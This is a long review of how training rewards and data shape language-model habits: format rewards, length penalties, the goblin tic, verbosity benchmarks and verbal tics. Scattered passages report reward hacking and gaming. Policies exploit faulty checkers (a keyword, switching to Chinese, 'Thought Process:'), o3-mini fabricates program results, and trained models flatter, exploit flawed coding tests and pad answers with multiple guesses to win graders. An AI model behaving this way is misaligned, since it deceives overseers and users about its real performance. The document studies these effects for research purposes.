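*Video-ToC* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a format reward is needed. Its 7-billion-parameter model, which answers questions about videos, was first trained to imitate 1,000 example responses with the reasoning and the answer in tags, then trained with GRPO on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. One version was rewarded only for correct answers, while the other also had a format reward.

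The versions trained with and without the format reward both followed the format in every test response. Accuracy on three benchmarks was 66.2%, 64.7% and 58.6% with the reward, and 66.1%, 65.0% and 58.6% without it. Tan and colleagues dropped the reward as unnecessary.

They point out that the version without the term still had a reason to use the tags. The checking program looks for the answer between the answer tags, so a correct answer in the wrong place may earn nothing. A run without a format reward can therefore still reward format. Before GRPO began, the imitation stage had also taught the model to follow the format well, so the term could add little. The near-identical results are weak evidence about a model that has never imitated tagged examples, which might need the term to learn the format at all.

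If Tan and colleagues' model has a habit of writing tags, imitation probably created the habit and the task reward maintained it. That would complicate a devaluation test, because the experimenter would be devaluing a format reward that the habit never depended on.

### Good form and wrong answers

A model's format can also improve while it does badly at the task. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to answer questions that need facts from several documents, such as who directed a film based on a certain author's book. The prompt includes the relevant documents among distractors. The fullest of the five templates requires a plan, a list of the documents the model will rely on, its reasoning and an answer, each in its own tags.

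Four rewards have equal weight. One is for putting all the tags in the right order, one for a correct answer and one for listing the right documents. The fourth comes from a judge, a larger language model that checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, stays within the listed documents, supports the answer and matches the text of the documents. A response with the wrong format gets nothing for its answer or its document list, but the judge still scores it. At the end of training, the average rewards were as follows.

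| Model size (parameters) | Format | Correct answer | Document list | Judge | Total out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 2.40 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.84 |
| 3 billion | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 3.18 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.67 |

The smallest model earned 60% of the available reward with almost no correct answers. The next size up broke the format more often but answered correctly about seven times as often. Following the format is evidently not a step toward answering correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that small models learn the output format before they can use it to derive an answer.

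After training, the smallest model's answers to test questions matched the reference exactly in 0.00%, 0.44% and 1.35% of cases on three benchmarks, down from 0.25%, 1.76% and 6.02% before training. Liu and colleagues partly attribute this drop to the model's difficulty in following the full template, but that explanation doesn't fit well with its format reward of 0.97 in training.

With either of two simpler templates, one that left out the plan and one that kept only the reasoning and the answer, the smallest model never matched a reference answer on any benchmark. The average word overlap between its answers and the reference was only 2% to 7%, so different wording alone doesn't explain the mismatches. Yet the judge passed between 84% and 92% of its responses as consistent and supported by the documents, up from at most 14% before training. Perhaps the model learned to write reasoning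 that claims very little, which gives a judge little to fault, but Liu and colleagues don't examine this.

These rewards, like the length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' runs, show that optimisation favours whatever the starting model can most easily change. A model with half a billion parameters can learn to write four pairs of tags in 312 training steps, but apparently can't learn to combine facts from several documents in that time. Its high format score is therefore weak evidence that it prefers tags.

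The templates also affected length, although no reward measured it. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 145 tokens with the full template, 89 without the plan, and 11 when it had to give only an answer. A format reward for a template with many parts is in effect a reward for length. The extra words were often useful, so the longer responses were not necessarily verbose. On one benchmark the full template gave 78.2% exact matches and the answer-only template 60.3%, though on another the gap was only 53.1% to 50.0%.

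### When a single word earns the reward

A faulty checker can act as an unintended style reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that verify answers. In one, Egashira and colleagues built checkers for arithmetic tasks that also accepted wrong answers with a certain feature. The policy trained with an accurate checker solved 85.6% of problems on a single attempt. The solve rate fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it accepted responses that opened with "Certainly".

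The damage depended on the expected reward gained by including the feature, multiplied by how often the policy included it at the start. If the checker accepted the feature only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it. This agrees with the KL formula, in which a reward has little effect on answers that the starting model almost never writes. It also suggests why developers may not notice a style reward. A checker's error rate on a fixed set of answers doesn't measure how often the policy will produce the feature after a few hundred updates.

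Similar things have happened with checkers that nobody sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language model acted as the judge and tended to accept responses that began with a typical opening for reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another run, the policy learned to append the kind of box used for final answers because the checking program looked for one.

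The language of a response can change for the same reason, even without a deliberate language reward like Mistral's. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a checker rejected correct answers in English, and the policy began answering in Chinese, though Chinese itself was not rewarded. A user of the trained model might think it prefers Chinese, when it only learned to get around a checker that is no longer there.

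Egashira and colleagues also ran an experiment close to removing a style reward partway through training, in which they replaced the faulty checker with an accurate one on some steps. An accurate check every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse took one every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded.

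The policy kept producing the feature through many steps in which the feature earned nothing, but that doesn't necessarily show a habit. The feature still earned reward on the other steps, and on the accurate steps it reduced reward only when the answer was wrong. Unless the prompt revealed which checker was in use, a policy that produced the feature purely for the reward would also have had no incentive to stop. The experiment would have been more informative if the researchers had permanently removed the faulty checker after a certain step and tracked how quickly the feature disappeared.

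### Gains from rewards that carry no information

When a model trained with a format reward writes tidier solutions and gets more problems right, it isn't safe to conclude that the reward taught it both. Shao and colleagues showed this in their 2025 work on spurious rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, with rewards that had nothing to do with whether its answers were right. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary.

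This is surprising because random rewards should cancel out. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that if each response's reward is a coin toss, its GRPO advantage is distributed symmetrically around zero. Training is then as likely to raise a given response's probability as to lower it.

Shao and colleagues suggested that the clipping rule upsets this balance. The rule limits each token's change relative to its current probability. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Repeated updates would then favour whatever the model already tends to write, even though the reward supplies no information about style. For this model, that includes reasoning laid out as program code.

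Chen and colleagues disagree, because they derive a limit on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that it is not a meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes a model's responses to a prompt vary less, but this doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues had seen little or no improvement outside Qwen. Their explanation is that a model that is usually right before training produces fewer wrong responses for random rewards to reinforce by accident, so it suffers less damage.

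Another explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random rewards might then only have helped it recall what it had memorised. In the study that measured these reconstruction rates, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have seen. The gains Shao and colleagues reported also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

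Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on arithmetic problems that they generated themselves. They used two copies of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers have released versions saved at many points in its training. One copy was saved at the end of pretraining on web text, and the other slightly later, after some additional training on more carefully chosen, task-focused text. Each copy wrote a set of responses. Mao and colleagues then trained both copies on both sets with identical random rewards, repeating each combination 16 times.

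| Responses written by | Copy that learned | Accuracy before | Best run after | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later copy gained more on average from the same responses and rewards. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference, because the number of wrong responses that happened to earn reward was the same for both copies. Mao and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on abilities that the model already has but doesn't use reliably.

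The best runs are a poor guide to what random rewards usually do. In the second row of the table, one run reached 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so most of the 16 runs must have gained little or lost accuracy. Someone who ran the experiment only once might see a large gain or none.

The cause is still disputed, but training with any reward, even one that carries no information, can change a model's accuracy and may strengthen styles it already had. An experimenter therefore needs a comparison run with random rewards before crediting a habit to a format reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend such baselines, along with tests on more than one family of models. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. The three format experiments by Kang, Tan and Liu and their colleagues also started from Qwen models, so it isn't clear how far their results apply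 to other models.

### Charging by the token

The usual length penalty, which Lamparth and colleagues used, lowers every answer's reward for each token it contains. Its weakness is most obvious on hard questions, where every sampled answer may be wrong and training then favours the shortest.

*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on logic puzzles of increasing difficulty. Responses generally grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but on the hardest ones in two categories, OpenAI's o3-mini gave shorter responses as it gave up on the full reasoning and invented shortcuts. Models also made up the results of running a program to solve the puzzle. An ordinary length penalty would favour a quick fabrication over a long, honest attempt when both fail.

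Many recipes therefore penalise length only when the answer is correct. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, use the reward

reward = α − β × (number of reasoning tokens) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

Like Li and colleagues' length factor, this rule doesn't reward a wrong answer for being short, but it can still favour a less accurate policy. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.002, and a policy reasons for 100 tokens and is right 60% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the average reward is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the policy cuts its reasoning to 50 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.9, and the average reward rises even if accuracy falls, as long as it stays above 0.48 / 0.9, or about 53%. GRPO's normalisation changes the exact trade-off between length and accuracy.

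Xie and colleagues applied this reward to models that can also reason without writing everything out. One of their models, based on Llama-3.2-1B, has an added component that can compress part of its reasoning into a single vector, a list of numbers that the model processes in place of the words. A second component predicts when compression is safe. Xie and colleagues first trained both components by supervised learning, then trained the whole system with GRPO and the conditional length penalty, without a KL penalty.

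The finished system wrote an average of about 26 reasoning tokens per problem, 58.4% fewer than the same model reasoning entirely in words, which implies about 62 tokens without compression. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The reduction combines the effects of all the training stages, so it doesn't measure the penalty's effect alone. Neither the token count nor the penalty includes reasoning held in the compressed vectors, so the system may reason as much as before.

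This resembles the substitution test only superficially. Xie and colleagues built the alternative to writing in words and trained the model to use it, so its use gives no evidence about whether the model was trying to keep its reasoning long.

The choice of what to cut matters at least as much as the amount. In another experiment by Xie and colleagues, a larger model, Qwen3-4B, solved 54.7% of GSM-Hard problems when it reasoned entirely in text. Accuracy fell to 17.3% when they compressed arbitrary stretches of its reasoning, but only to 51.8% when they left the numbers as text and compressed the rest. A reward that counts tokens doesn't distinguish between a number that the next step needs and a phrase that only introduces it, so the policy can learn the difference only from wrong answers.

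Tan and colleagues tried to discourage unnecessary reasoning without a length term. Before training, they had a model answer each question eight times without reasoning. They then weighted each question by exp(−s), where s is the share of correct answers, so that questions that need reasoning counted for more. After they removed very easy and very hard questions, the weights ranged from about 0.47 to 0.78. GRPO's normalisation would have cancelled the weight if they had put it in the reward, so they multiplied the advantages by it instead. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.0 points on three benchmarks.

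The weighting seems unlikely to reduce overthinking on easy questions as well, though they expected it to. A lower weight shrinks the advantages of both correct and wrong answers, and neither advantage depends on length. The model therefore learns less from an easy question, but it has no incentive to answer more briefly.

Length can also change when the reward has no explicit length term. Zhao and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles, with rewards from a program that checked the solutions, and the models' chains of reasoning grew longer as their accuracy improved. This fits the distinction Li and colleagues draw between a scorer that rewards length and a task on which length helps.

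A token limit can act as a hidden penalty on long responses. A response that reaches the limit has no final answer, so it usually earns nothing, however good the reasoning was. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising such responses adds noise to the reward, and that leaving them out of the updates helped when the limit was low but not when it was high. Liu and colleagues limited their three smaller models to 256 tokens, which leaves little room above the 145 that their largest model used on average for the full template.

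### The prompt as a cue

A test of how widely a format reward's effects apply should above all change the prompt's format instruction. Tan and colleagues used the same prompt, which asked for tags, in training and testing. Their model's perfect compliance could therefore come from a habit of writing tags or from following the instruction.

Liu and colleagues tested their largest model on news articles unlike its training material. Exact matches rose from 56.6% before training to 63.5% after it, and the share of responses that the judge passed rose from 19.0% to 48.7%. The gains evidently did not depend on the original topics, but the prompt still contained the full template, which was the most obvious cue.

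Mao and colleagues instead changed the cue during training. They replaced the questions in their arithmetic prompts with random tokens, which left nothing to solve. One version of the prompt kept an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on its own line in a set format. The other version was entirely random tokens. The rewards were random in both cases. They trained the model with 32 random seeds for each version, then tested it on real arithmetic problems.

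The model solved 20.5% of the test problems before training. When the training prompts included the instruction, the best run ended at 68.5%. Without it, every measurement in every run stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model never saw a real problem in training, and its rewards carried no information, so whatever improved in the successful runs was something the instruction could already elicit. This could include how the model lays out an answer as well as how it calculates. Mao and colleagues report the same pattern in a Qwen and a Llama model.

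This result suggests that the instruction brings out behaviour that training can then strengthen, and that without the instruction there was apparently nothing relevant to strengthen. If so, behaviour acquired this way is more likely to be a habit tied to its context than a general one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Mao and colleagues measured accuracy on arithmetic, and a general habit such as numbering steps might have spread to other prompts without affecting the score.

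Each of Zhao and colleagues' puzzles can be written in mathematical notation, in a compact format designed for machines, or as a story about which cookies will make Alice happy. The models' gains from training carried over to larger puzzles, but only to a limited extent from one way of writing a puzzle to another. This result concerns skill more than style, but it shows that a trained behaviour can depend on narrow cues even when the underlying task is the same.

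A clean test of a format reward would need to vary the reward and the instruction separately. An experimenter could take a model that has not been trained to imitate tagged examples and train three copies of it on mathematics, all with a prompt that asks for tags. One copy would be rewarded for format, another only for correct answers, and the third at random. The grading program would have to find answers without relying on the tags, because otherwise the copy rewarded for correctness would also be rewarded for format. The experimenter would then remove the request for tags and test all three copies on mathematics problems, recipes and emails.

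If the copy with the format reward wrote tags around its recipes and the other two did not, the reward would have produced a habit that many kinds of prompt can trigger, or possibly a liking for tags. If it used tags only for mathematics, the habit would depend on the kind of question. If it stopped using tags as soon as the prompt no longer requested them, it would probably have learned only to follow that request more reliably. Training this copy further without the format reward would show how long any habit lasts. The task reward would have to stay so that the copy kept learning while tags earned nothing.

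## Habits observed in deployed models

Outsiders can't train copies of ChatGPT or Claude with and without a particular reward, and companies rarely publish such comparisons for the models they sell. The public evidence is mostly one company investigation, a benchmark of overlong answers, counts of words and formatting, and users' complaints. The investigation, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, concerns a few odd words. These are easier to follow through training than headings, which many answers contain for good reason.

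### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

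GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and this time the company looked at where the words clustered. They were especially common with the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for an enthusiastic mentor who would undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with the personality as without it ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5)).

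The reward can't explain all of that ratio, because the prompt also asked for playfulness, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask about fantasy games more often than other users.

To look for a reward that might explain the creature words, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. But that reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and outputs with goblins may be more playful in other ways too, so the creature words may not be what raised the scores. The researchers who removed bold text and lists from answers and scored them again avoided this problem. OpenAI describes no similar test with the goblins removed.

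The Nerdy reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy prompt, but when the company tracked mentions over training, they grew by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. The company concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses.

### From one personality to the next model

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and because some of the rewarded outputs happen to mention creatures, the model mentions them more often. Developers then use some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on those examples also learns to mention creatures, and its own outputs may become examples in turn. Supervised fine-tuning does not use the reward, so the habit can continue after the reward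 is removed.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Its account doesn't establish whether the Nerdy reward was also active during that training, so GPT-5.5 may have picked up the habit by imitating the examples, from the reward, or both.

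OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it had to rely on a prompt instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant to the query. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who like the goblins.

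Retiring the Nerdy personality would have reduced mentions of goblins even if the model's weights had not changed. If Nerdy responses had mentioned goblins only as often as other responses did, total mentions would have dropped to about 34% of their former level. Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking did drop after mid-March, and OpenAI attributes this to the retirement. The drop is evidence that the prompt was a strong cue. The rise in GPT-5.5 is better evidence of a change in the weights, because it happened without the Nerdy prompt.

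The reward was removed and the data filtered at about the same time, so the absence of goblins in a later model would not show which change mattered.

### Equal growth with and without the prompt

The KL formula predicts more uses of "goblin" where the Nerdy reward applied and no change elsewhere, so the growth elsewhere must come from how the network generalises. The simplest candidate explanation is that training raised the word's score across contexts.

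Before each word, a language model gives every candidate a score, and the candidate's probability is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all candidates. If training adds δ to the score of "goblin" in every context, its probability changes from p to

p × exp(δ) / (1 − p + p × exp(δ))

When p is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the probability is multiplied by about exp(δ). With δ = 1.1, a word that had a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the Nerdy prompt and 1 in 100,000 elsewhere becomes about three times as likely in both places. A shared shift would therefore raise both probabilities by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged.

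Reusing outputs as training examples would probably raise the two rates in different proportions. If imitation added 1 in 10,000 to the probability in both contexts, the Nerdy rate would rise by only 10%, while the rate elsewhere would become eleven times as high. Growth in equal proportion looks more like an effect of weights that all prompts share than of imitation, which may have mattered more from one model to the next.

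Training could have made the model more likely to use playful metaphors in general, rather than only shifting the score of one word. The raccoons and pigeons suggest this kind of broader change. Another reward, active on all prompts, could also have favoured creatures, which would explain the habit without any transfer. A run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this, but OpenAI reports none. OpenAI is also the only source for these figures, and it published percentages without the underlying counts.

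The same shift would look different for headings, because they are common. With δ = 1.1, a context in which 1% of answers start with a heading would go to 2.9%, but one in which 30% do would go to only 56%. The log-odds change by the same amount in every context, so someone who looked for equal relative growth would wrongly conclude that the habit had not spread evenly.

### How far the goblins reached

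The scope test is whether a behaviour appears in situations unlike those where training rewarded it. By this test, the goblins were a general habit, since they appeared without the Nerdy prompt, though the 78-fold difference shows that the prompt made them much more common. Codex is weaker evidence of a general habit than it seems, because a coding tool may resemble the original cue. The company partly concedes this when it jokes that Codex is "quite nerdy".

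The forum post *the goblins are the paperclips*, published on LessWrong soon after the company's account, argues that no agent or strategic decision was involved. It attributes the spread to the reuse of rewarded outputs as training data and to updates to shared parameters. Those mechanisms are enough to explain the figures, though they don't rule out a liking for goblins. The post also points out that a text search could find this habit because it had shrunk to a single noun. A drift in formatting, or in how a model frames ambiguous questions, would be harder to notice.

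Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the spread under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, flattering users and exploiting flawed tests in coding tasks. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, which makes 120 trained models, and they tested each one under its own prompt and the others. They define narrowness as

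rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

Some habits were much narrower than others. Goblins trained under "You are a helpful assistant" appeared almost regardless of the prompt, while goblins trained under some other prompts appeared mostly under the prompt used in training. Zhao and colleagues could partly predict this difference by measuring, before training, how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activations from their position with the default prompt. Training under prompts that moved the activations further produced narrower habits, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

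They also tested which part of the input triggered the habit. One layer at a time, they replaced the trained model's activations with the untrained model's, either at the system prompt or at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Narrow habits weakened most when the replacement was at the system prompt, and broad habits when it was at the start of the assistant's turn. Every conversation contains those starting tokens, so this is roughly what we should expect of a general habit, which needs no cue more specific than the start of a reply.

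Training history also affected how far a habit spread beyond the prompt it was trained under. After goblin training under a playful prompt, the goblin rate under that prompt was 62 points above the average under other prompts. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught the model to answer under the playful prompt as it would by default. The gap then fell only to 51 points for goblins, but from 26 to 6 for flattery. A company's model goes through many training stages under many prompts, so the effects of the same reward might spread more in one release than in the next.

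These runs taught the goblin habit by imitation rather than reward, so they reproduce only its transfer. Their measure of spread also differs from OpenAI's. If a habit tripled both under the Nerdy prompt and outside it, OpenAI's comparison would show an even spread, but the gap in percentage points between the two would also triple, so the runs' measure of narrowness would rise.

### Overlong answers to short questions

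YapBench measures excess length in the answers of 76 models, although length has no counterpart to the goblin audit. The benchmark, described in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026), has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Each is paired with the shortest adequate answer, such as "George Orwell" (13 characters) for "Who wrote 1984?" A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond that length, and its overall score is the average of its median scores on three kinds of prompt. The models received no system prompt, and any separately reported reasoning doesn't count toward the score.

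When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered "Jupiter". DeepSeek-v3.2 listed Jupiter's size, mass, type and most famous feature in bullet points, then added a closing sentence.

| Model | Unclear or empty messages | Factual questions | One-line code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
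| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 42 | 155 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

All four models are among the ten least wordy, but they add extra text in different places. Grok 4 Fast adds almost nothing to code but about 150 characters to a factual answer. GPT-5.2 is fairly brief with facts and code but not when a message is unclear. If training had simply made a model less likely to stop, the extra text should appear in every column. These look more like several habits, each triggered by a narrower kind of prompt, or the result of developers training for bare code and leaving other answers alone.

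Borisov and colleagues interpret the extra text in replies to unclear messages as a learned tendency to offer help before asking what the user needs. They also say, correctly, that the padding on factual questions is consistent with preference training that favours length, but the benchmark tests only finished models and can't separate that cause from others. They acknowledge that the minimal answers involve judgment. The benchmark has no prompts yet for which a long answer is right, so a model that was curt about everything would do very well.

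Newer models scored slightly worse. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and score was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Even if there were no trend, a correlation that large would turn up about 12% of the time in a sample of this size.

### Growth in output length

Other figures show a much steeper rise. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, cites measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI. On benchmark questions, average output length multiplied by about 2.2 each year for ordinary models and by about 5 for reasoning models. Reasoning models now write about eight times as many tokens as ordinary ones.

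This growth is consistent with the weak trend in YapBench, which counts only the text users see in reply to easy questions. Questions in other benchmarks are often hard, and a reasoning model's token count includes its working. A model could therefore write far more each year without its visible answers to easy questions getting longer. Some of the growth also comes from settings. According to DatologyAI, raising OpenAI's reasoning effort setting from medium to high increases output by a factor of 1.6 without any retraining.

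Factors other than reward can also lengthen a model's responses. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning made Mistral's smallest reasoning model, with 3 billion parameters, very wordy and repetitive, and that the model sometimes never stopped. Training it to match the output probabilities of a stronger model reduced the problem. Both steps came before any reinforcement learning. DatologyAI's own experiments suggest that training data can also shorten responses. Its models for answering questions about images learned from data chosen to be correct and concise, and they average about 30 tokens per response. Qwen3.5-4B, a reasoning model the same size as DatologyAI's 4-billion-parameter model, averages 1,284 tokens and is about one point more accurate. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in this result, and the two models differ in much more than their data. Its comparison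 with its own model trained on uncurated data is cleaner. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on curated data needed less than half as much computation per correct answer and was 14 points more accurate.

### Verbal tics

Apart from length, most complaints are about phrasing. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 for eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. They define a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need." This covers stock openings, praise for ordinary questions, formulaic contrasts and headings in short exchanges. Tics are hard to count under this definition because a recurring phrase may be appropriate every time, as most mentions of frogs in OpenAI's data were.

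Wu and colleagues propose measuring both the share of responses in which a pattern occurs and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. If 40 of 100 answers end with an offer of further help and a reader judges 30 of those offers unnecessary, the shares are 40% and 30%. Only the second share measures a tic, and it requires human judgment. Wu and colleagues made no measurements of their own.

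The evidence on deployed models is uneven, and the careful studies mostly concern older ones. For example, Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that GPT-3.5 overused in scientific abstracts. They thought preference training was a plausible contributor, but an exploratory test with human readers left the mechanism unsettled. For the newest models, the review relies on company statements and scattered user reports, some of them favourable. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 puts its main point earlier than before, after complaints about jargon. One user found GPT-6 Astra's prose denser and more tiring than that of earlier GPT models and guessed that the cause was an effort to save tokens. If the guess is right, pressure against length has led to a new complaint about style, but a single forum post is weak evidence.

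Habits are also hard to compare over time because a developer can replace a model without changing its name. Wu and colleagues report that on 25 September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a version of the same name that repeated itself less in tool calls. Outputs collected under that name on 24 and 26 September would therefore come from different models.

### Formatting without a reward

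*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) proposes an explanation of AI style that doesn't involve reward. A language model's training text contains everything from novels to forum posts, but people mostly ask assistants to explain things. Explanatory documents have far more headings and lists than average. Suppose they make up 2% of the text and have 10 headings per 1,000 words, while the rest has none. The average is then 0.2 headings per 1,000 words, but a model that imitates its training text perfectly and receives only requests for explanations would use 10, which is 50 times as many. Mahapatra calls this context shift, and adds that starting a list makes further list items likely, so the style sustains itself.

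One study compared how often 24 features appeared in human-written text and in the responses of 13 models to 15 prompts on topics such as remote work and climate change. In the models' responses, headings were on average 169 times as common as in the human text, bullet points 31 times and "in conclusion" 50 times. Semicolons appeared at about 3% of the human rate, and em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing, at 18%.

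The main evidence against reward is a comparison of four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each figure is an average over all the features, given as a multiple of the human rate.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

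Mahapatra concludes that alignment training is not the cause, because none of the differences is statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, since three of the four averages more than doubled and a test on 24 highly variable features would miss all but very large effects.

The largest increase, however, is exaggerated by the choice of human text. Headings were about 2,100 times as common in the output of OLMo's instruction-tuned version as in the human text, which accounts for about 87 of the 104.6. But the human text used for OLMo comes from a corpus with almost no headings. Headings are about 800 times as common in the corpus used for most of the other models, and compared with that corpus, OLMo's rate would be only about 2.6 times the human rate.

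The base models are better evidence for context shift, because they used far more headings and stock phrases than the human text despite having no preference training. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, used "delve into" the most, which suggests that preference training alone did not put such words into assistants. But recent base models may have trained on web pages written by chatbots, and would then have inherited habits that rewards gave earlier models, much as GPT-5.5 inherited the habit of mentioning goblins.

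All 15 prompts ask for an analysis or a discussion, where context shift should work best, and Mahapatra says he has not verified the mechanism causally. If he is right about headings in essays, they are a context-bound habit learned in pretraining, with no reward to devalue. His explanation fits less well when different models answer the same request differently. YapBench asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-v3.2 the same question about the largest planet, and only one of them used bullet points.

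## Tests on trained models: instructions, choices and internal signals

The YapBench prompts don't specify a length, so a model can answer one with five bullet points without violating any instruction. If a user asks for brevity and the model still pads its answer, it is not following the request and probably isn't trying to please that user, although it might be unable to comply.

### Padding after a request for brevity

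Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions whose reference answers were one to three words long. Four of the five datasets required the model to find the answer in long documents, and the fifth consisted of reworked exam questions. The prompt told each model to be as concise as possible and to use a single phrase if it could. Zhang and colleagues counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose and called the behaviour verbosity compensation, by analogy with how people hesitate when unsure.

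All 14 models showed this behavior. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average rate, at 13.6%. GPT-4o averaged 29.4% but reached 50.4% on questions about whole books and film scripts. Mistral 7B's rate ranged from 41% to 64%, depending on the dataset.

The threshold for verbosity is strict. When asked whether Dracula or Pistacia is the genus with more species, one model incorrectly replied "Pistacia has more species", which counts as verbose. These rates therefore measure much milder verbosity than that of a bulleted essay about Jupiter.

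Models padded more when they were likely to be wrong. On average, verbose responses contained about 12 percentage points less of the reference answer than concise ones, even though longer responses have more chances to include the right words. In four models that Zhang and colleagues examined, measures of uncertainty also rose with response length, with a sharp increase at around three tokens.

One possible explanation for the extra words is that when a model is unsure, no informative first word stands out, so it starts with something safe, such as a word from the question. A sentence can't end there, so the model has to continue. If so, a model could write longer answers when unsure without having a habit of length or a preference for it. However, the evidence is a qualitative look at first-token probabilities, and hard questions could cause both the uncertainty and the extra words.

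Some of the padding could also be a way to win a grader's approval, since listing several possible answers raises the chance that the grader finds the right one. For example, when one model was asked what costumes a group of teenagers had to wear, it listed "Pig, donkey, rabbit", and the correct answer was bunny costumes. Nearly half of Gemini 1.5 Flash's verbose and imperfect answers about research papers were lists of this kind. On the exam questions, it mostly repeated the question.

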